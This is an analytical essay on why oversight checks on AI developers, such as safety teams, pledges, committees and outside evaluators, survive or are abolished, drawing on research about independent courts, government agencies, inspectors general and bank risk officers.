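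The drawback of having no access is ignorance, which affects what outsiders ask for. Critics who can't tell which of next year's models will be dangerous have good reason to oppose all of them. That may be the right policy if the danger is as great as they believe, but it also makes them look as if they would object to any model. A developer can then reply that its critics don't understand the technology, while withholding the evidence that would help them understand it.

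Developers also lobby the authorities that are supposed to act on critics' warnings. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* makes a similar accusation against companies that had publicly warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Bores and Public Citizen both oppose the companies, and a company can sincerely want regulation while objecting to a badly written bill. A legislator can test whether a company is sincere by asking which audit requirement it would support.

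Funding is also lopsided. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed Bores's run for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Campaigners may welcome the help, but part of their political strength would then come from a company they are supposed to criticise.

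Their own donors can create the same difficulty. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is also the main funder of Coefficient Giving, one of the largest sources of grants for AI safety. Some of Anthropic's newly rich employees may also give money to groups that work on AI risk. These groups can still criticise Anthropic. But if a donor with Anthropic shares provides 70% of a group's budget, the group risks most of its income by campaigning against an Anthropic release, even if the donor has never asked for anything. A group can reduce the problem by disclosing its largest donors and their stakes in AI companies, and by keeping enough in reserve to survive a year without any one donor.

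## Test whether the check will last

A campaign group with a year's money in reserve can survive losing a donor. A check inside an AI company is more vulnerable because the leaders it restrains can usually abolish it, whether by closing a safety team, rewriting a policy or letting an evaluator's contract run out. Governments could do much the same to their judges, and many have. Research on why other governments leave their judges alone gives some idea of when a company might tolerate a check.

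### Why rival parties accept independent courts

Stephenson (2003) argues in *When the Devil Turns …* that people with political power accept courts that limit it because an independent court lets competing parties restrain each other. The party in office obeys rulings it dislikes because it wants its opponents to do the same when they are in power.

In Stephenson's model, this arrangement lasts only if the courts are moderate and the parties compete closely enough, dislike risk, and look ahead. An invented example shows why each condition matters. Two parties each win half of all elections and rate their situation in each term on a scale from 0 to 10.

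| | In office | In opposition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent court | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Moderate court | 8 | 6 | 7 |

A governing party gains 2 points this term by ignoring the court. If its rival then ignores the court too, the party loses an average of 2 points in every later term. It will usually obey, but not if one of the conditions fails:

- Competition: a party that expects to win 90% of elections would average 7.8 with the court and 9 without it. It does better without the court once its chance of winning exceeds 75%.
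- Foresight: a party that values each term only 40% as much as the one before counts its future losses as about 1.3 points, which is less than the 2 it gains now.
- Moderation: if the court is so biased that one party rates its situation at 4 whether or not it governs, that party would prefer to have no court and average 5.
- Dislike of risk: a party that doesn't mind gambling might rate life under the court at 7 in office and 3 in opposition. That also averages 5, so the court is worth nothing to it.

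Stephenson reported that a preliminary test supported his main predictions. *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 2001) used a similar theory to explain differences between Japanese and American judges. American parties have regularly replaced each other, but one party governed Japan almost continuously from 1955 to 1993, so it had little need for judges who might protect it if it lost power.

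The theory works less well where democracy is less secure. *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2024) compared 97 democracies and found that political competition was associated with more independent courts in advanced democracies but less independent courts in developing ones. *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter by the political scientist Maria Popova, helps to explain this. A ruler who may soon lose office, and who doesn't trust the next government to respect the courts either, has a strong reason to pressure judges now. A chief executive whose company is running out of money may have a similar reason to pressure a safety committee.

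### What could take the place of alternation

Larkfield's safety researchers will never become its next managers, so its chief executive gains her 2 points by ignoring them and loses nothing later. For a check to last, something else has to penalize her for removing it or make her expect to need it herself.

Leaders might want a check because they are unsure of their own future. Ginsburg's *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* describes judicial review as insurance for politicians who expect to lose power. Ginsburg tested the idea on Eastern Europe by comparing the design of each country's constitutional court with the strength of its largest party. Similarly, founders who don't know which of them will run the company in five years have a reason to agree on strict rules. That reason weakens once one of them is firmly in charge, so critics should ask for protection early.

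Disagreement among the leaders can also help the check last. Boston argues in *Political competition and judicial independence* that a legislature divided among many parties makes courts more independent, however likely the government is to change, because the legislators struggle to enact their own plans. A board split between two camps might likewise accept an outside evaluator's judgement because neither camp trusts the other's, but a single appointment could end the split.

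Stephenson's *Court of Public Opinion* (2003) shows in a model that voters who know less than their government can sometimes force it to give courts power. An AI company's customers are in a similar position because they can't inspect an unreleased AI system. They might insist that someone independent inspect it, provided they would notice if the company dismissed that person.

A company can also give other people a stake in the check. Politicians in parliamentary systems can't easily bind the next government by law, so they sometimes spread the benefits of a policy widely, which makes it painful to reverse. If Larkfield's insurance policy and hospital contracts require a favourable report from an outside evaluator, the chief executive can't drop the evaluator without losing insurance and customers.

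The closest equivalent to parties alternating in power is probably the lead in AI passing between companies, which has happened several times. A developer that is ahead this year might accept a common rule because it expects to want its rivals restrained next year. This incentive would support a shared evaluator or an industry standard better than a committee within one company. It would disappear if a developer believed its next model would give it a permanent lead, because that developer would be like a party that expects to win nearly every election.

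### How long protected agencies survive

Governments create and abolish agencies often enough for researchers to measure how long they last. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) tracks 423 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, the government had closed or substantially reorganised 250 of them (59%).

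Congress protects some agencies from the president, for instance by giving their leaders fixed terms. Lewis estimated how much longer these agencies last than others, after accounting for factors such as what each agency did, whether a board ran it, and whether it was meant to be temporary.

| Protection | Estimated effect on the chance of surviving fifty years |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by law | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than if the executive created it |
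| The agency avoids the White House's normal budget review | Close to 60%, against 20% |
| The leaders serve fixed terms | About 35%, against 25% |
| The law limits how many leaders can come from one party | More than twice as high |

Passing a law to abolish an agency is harder than signing an order to do so, which explains part of the first result. But fixed terms and party limits do little to stop Congress from closing an agency. Lewis suggests that they help instead by keeping the agency's policies close to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close it. He assumed this rather than measuring it. If he is right, an agency lasts partly because someone powerful outside it likes its work.

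Even for agencies created by law, the risk of termination rose by 65% when a different party took the White House. Agencies run by boards or commissions were less durable than those with a single head, other things being equal. Boards and commissions were much more durable when their members had fixed terms and came from both parties. A developer's advisory panel without such protections may therefore be easier to abolish than an office with one well-known head.

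These estimates don't prove that the protections caused the agencies to survive, because Congress may have given the most protection to agencies it already valued. The study also treats mergers as terminations, even though an agency's supporters may welcome a merger. For example, the government eliminated four smaller narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, which presumably pleased people who wanted stricter enforcement. An agency can also survive but lose the independence that made it useful.

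### Seventeen dismissals and a Supreme Court ruling

US inspectors general look for waste and misconduct within government departments. The president can dismiss them, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17, including all but two of those in cabinet departments. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each of the 17 received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities".

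Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, according to CBS News, but she refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that they couldn't show irreparable harm, because the law would have kept them in their posts for only another 30 days. Trump could then have dismissed them again, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

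The law gave the inspectors general a right to delay their dismissal but not to prevent it, and the court would not enforce even the delay. Congress, which should have received the notice, did not get them reinstated either. Their offices survived, so they would not count as failures in a study like Lewis's.

A stronger protection failed the next year. Since 1935, a Supreme Court precedent had let Congress bar presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. On 29 June 2026, the court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that dozens of other agencies have similar rules, which are now on "precarious legal footing". The same day, the court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the institution's distinct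 history.

The ruling matters to critics of AI developers because the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and the president can now dismiss its commissioners if he dislikes where the investigation is going. The ruling also shows that many protections can depend on one legal decision, because it put in doubt most of the laws Congress had written for separate agencies over several decades.

### What strong risk officers did for banks

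A check can also last for years and achieve nothing. Banks offer some evidence on whether internal critics reduce risk, because a bank's losses eventually become public.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The index includes whether the chief risk officer is a senior executive, how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee meets. Banks that scored highly in 2006, before the financial crisis, held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that caused much of the damage. They also had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

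The safer banks might have had more cautious owners or chief executives. To reduce that problem, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself between 2000 and 2008, and still found less risk when its risk controls were stronger. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which extends the period to 1995–2010, also links strong controls to a higher return on assets. These results don't rule out other explanations, since a bank that becomes more cautious may strengthen its risk controls and reduce its lending at the same time.

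Creating a committee seems less useful. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. Many large banks had one before the law required it, and the committee might help a bank manage the risks it has chosen without making it choose fewer. The two findings are compatible because the index measures the risk staff's standing as well as whether the bank has a committee.

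The comparison between a committee and a senior officer is useful to AI companies, but their shareholders may have less reason than a bank's to keep a risk officer. An officer who stops a bad loan saves the bank's own money, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company.

### What happened to AI companies' teams and pledges

The table lists some prominent safety and ethics arrangements at AI developers. The dates and reasons come from company announcements and press reports, including Bloomberg's on Superalignment and Platformer's on Mission Alignment.

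| Team or rule | Start | End or revision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | 2017 | Closed in March 2023 | Product teams and a central office also did responsible AI work |
| Google's pledge not to build AI weapons | June 2018 | Dropped in February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI, and companies should help governments protect national security |
| Meta's Responsible AI team | 2019 | Split up in November 2023 | To bring staff closer to product development |
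| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | Disbanded in May 2024 | To integrate the work across OpenAI's research |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 | Pausing alone would not help if rivals continued |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | May 2024 | Altman left it in September 2024, and officials made it a condition of the restructuring in October 2025 | To make its oversight independent |
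| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Not announced | Disbanded in October 2024 | Its head left to work independently, and the staff joined other teams |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | September 2024 | Disbanded in February 2026 | Routine reorganisation |

OpenAI promised to give its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The team lasted ten months. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. The public promise did little for the team because it still had to ask the company's leaders for access to the computers.

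AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for AI that could match humans at most work. Miles Brundage, who led the team, said when he left that neither was ready. Mission Alignment explained the company's mission to staff and the public. None of these three teams could veto a release, so closing them removed advice rather than formal powers. Their members often moved to other teams and may have continued the same research. But a researcher who joins a product team gets a new manager and no longer has colleagues whose main job is to raise the same concerns.

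The list probably makes the industry look worse than it is, because reporters cover failures, such as a team closing, more than they cover teams that survive. Research on government agencies once had the opposite bias. In the 1970s the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, and found that about 15% of the earlier group had closed. Lewis points out that this method missed every agency created and closed between those years, so agencies seemed to last longer than they did.

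To measure fairly how long AI safety teams last, a researcher would list every team that existed on a certain date, including the obscure ones, and check a few years later whether each one still existed and whether it had changed any decisions. Nobody has published such a study, so it would be a mistake to calculate an average lifespan from the table.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

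Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Supporters considered this the strongest promise any developer had made. The policy's third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

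Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company argued that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and safer ones would lose the ability to do useful research. It had also hoped that governments would turn such promises into rules for everyone, but they had moved slowly. Tests of dangerous capabilities often gave unclear results, which made it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

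*Pacing the Frontier* later made the same argument about rivals, and it is a strong one. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company. Critics inside the company can still ask for a pause, and its leaders can still agree to one, but if the leaders refuse, the critics can no longer say that the company is breaking its word.

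The revision also requires Anthropic to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks, and under some conditions to get outside reviews of those reports. Critics therefore gained information but lost a rule they could hold the company to. Anthropic acted lawfully, since the policy let its board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Others can amend the Trust's own powers. A promise to an outside party, with a penalty for breaking it, would have been much harder to withdraw.

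### Two weak checks, or one strong one

A company could try to protect itself against the loss of one check by having several. Suppose Larkfield has an advisory panel, and there is a 20% chance each year that someone abolishes it. The chance that it lasts five years is:

0.80⁵ = 33%

Now add an outside evaluator with the same yearly risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them lasts five years is:

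1 − (1 − 0.33)² = 55%

The risks are unlikely to be independent, because one event could remove both. A new chief executive might dislike all interference, or Larkfield might be preparing to sell shares. Suppose such a shared cause has a 10% chance of occurring each year and accounts for part of each check's 20%. There is a 59% chance that it doesn't occur in five years (0.90⁵). If it doesn't, each check has a 55% chance of surviving its other risks, and the chance that at least one does is 80%. The overall chance is:

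0.59 × 0.80 = 47%

The second check therefore adds 14 percentage points instead of 22. Each further check of the same kind would add less, and even a hundred couldn't raise the chance above 59%. Larkfield could reach 59% with the panel alone if it halved the panel's yearly risk to 10%. Before creating another committee, a designer should ask what could abolish all the existing ones at once.

Two checks may also depend on each other. If the evaluator can find a dangerous fault but only the panel can delay the release, Larkfield needs both. The chance that both last is 11% if their risks are independent. It rises to 18% with the shared cause, because checks that tend to fail together also tend to last together.

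The 20% is invented, and the yearly risk wouldn't stay constant in practice. Among Lewis's agencies, the risk appeared to rise at first and fall later. A check that has already survived one hostile chief executive probably has a better chance of lasting than a new one.

### Six conditions for a check that lasts

The best-supported condition for a lasting check is an outside ally who can enforce it. Lewis's agencies seem to have lasted longer when Congress had a reason to keep them. OpenAI's charity kept control of the business when two attorneys general had the power to intervene. The inspectors general, however, had only a judge who agreed with them but could do little to help. These cases differ enough to make a coincidence unlikely, but none isolates the ally's effect. An ally may also lose interest or change sides, so having two that answer to different people is safer.

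There is also fairly good evidence that rules last longer when the company cannot amend them alone. Agencies that Congress created lasted much longer than those the executive could abolish by itself, but Google and Anthropic could each withdraw a pledge on their own. The evidence from AI companies is still one-sided, because OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is only a year old and no one has tried to withdraw from it. The FTC case shows that courts can change their minds and undo even a rule that those it restrains do not control.

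The next thing to check is whether the critic has independent funding. Agencies that avoided the normal budget review were nearly three times as likely to survive fifty years, but there were only 39 of them, and they included unusual bodies such as Amtrak and the Congressional Budget Office. Superalignment's trouble getting computers also suggests that independent resources matter. An AI safety team's budget has to include computing power as well as salaries. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat showed that a central fund can help make auditors more honest, which is a different benefit from lasting longer.

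Fixed terms added only about 10 percentage points to an agency's chance of surviving fifty years, and the statistical support for that was weaker than for the other protections. Lewis also cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board by appointing new members. Terms work better if they end at different times. A new chief executive needs three years to appoint a majority of a five-member panel if one seat expires each year, but only one year if all the members serve one-year terms that end together.

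There is little direct evidence that a right to information makes a check last. The case for it is mostly practical, because a committee that isn't told about new models may not notice that the company has begun to bypass it. A developer could require its staff to send test results to the committee automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether to tell it.

Regular use has the weakest evidence, but the argument for it is reasonable. Leaders can quietly abolish a committee that hasn't met for a year, but people will notice if a committee that reviews every release stops. But Stephenson's courts had to be moderate for politicians to tolerate them, and a committee that blocked half of Larkfield's releases would soon make powerful enemies. The committee could stay active by making smaller requests, such as another week of testing or a clearer warning to customers, and block releases only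 when the danger is serious.

Whether a check lasts also depends on what happens when nobody is there to use it. After the FTC ruling, the Congressional Research Service listed minimum attendance and larger voting majorities among the rules Congress could still set for agencies. Under a minimum attendance rule, an empty seat may stop an agency from acting. At an AI company, the effect of a vacancy could depend on how the committee's power is defined. If Larkfield can't release a model until its committee approves, the chief executive has a strong reason to fill empty seats. But she can get her way by leaving them empty if Larkfield can release any model to which the committee hasn't objected.

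Even a well-protected check can stop being useful as circumstances change. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways, because "Transportation should be no political football." As president in the 1940s, he complained that American transport policy was fragmented and hard to coordinate, partly because of the arrangements he had supported. A committee designed to oversee today's chatbots could be similarly ill-suited to later systems. Its charter could require a review every five years and let the company change the committee's powers only if an outside body agrees.
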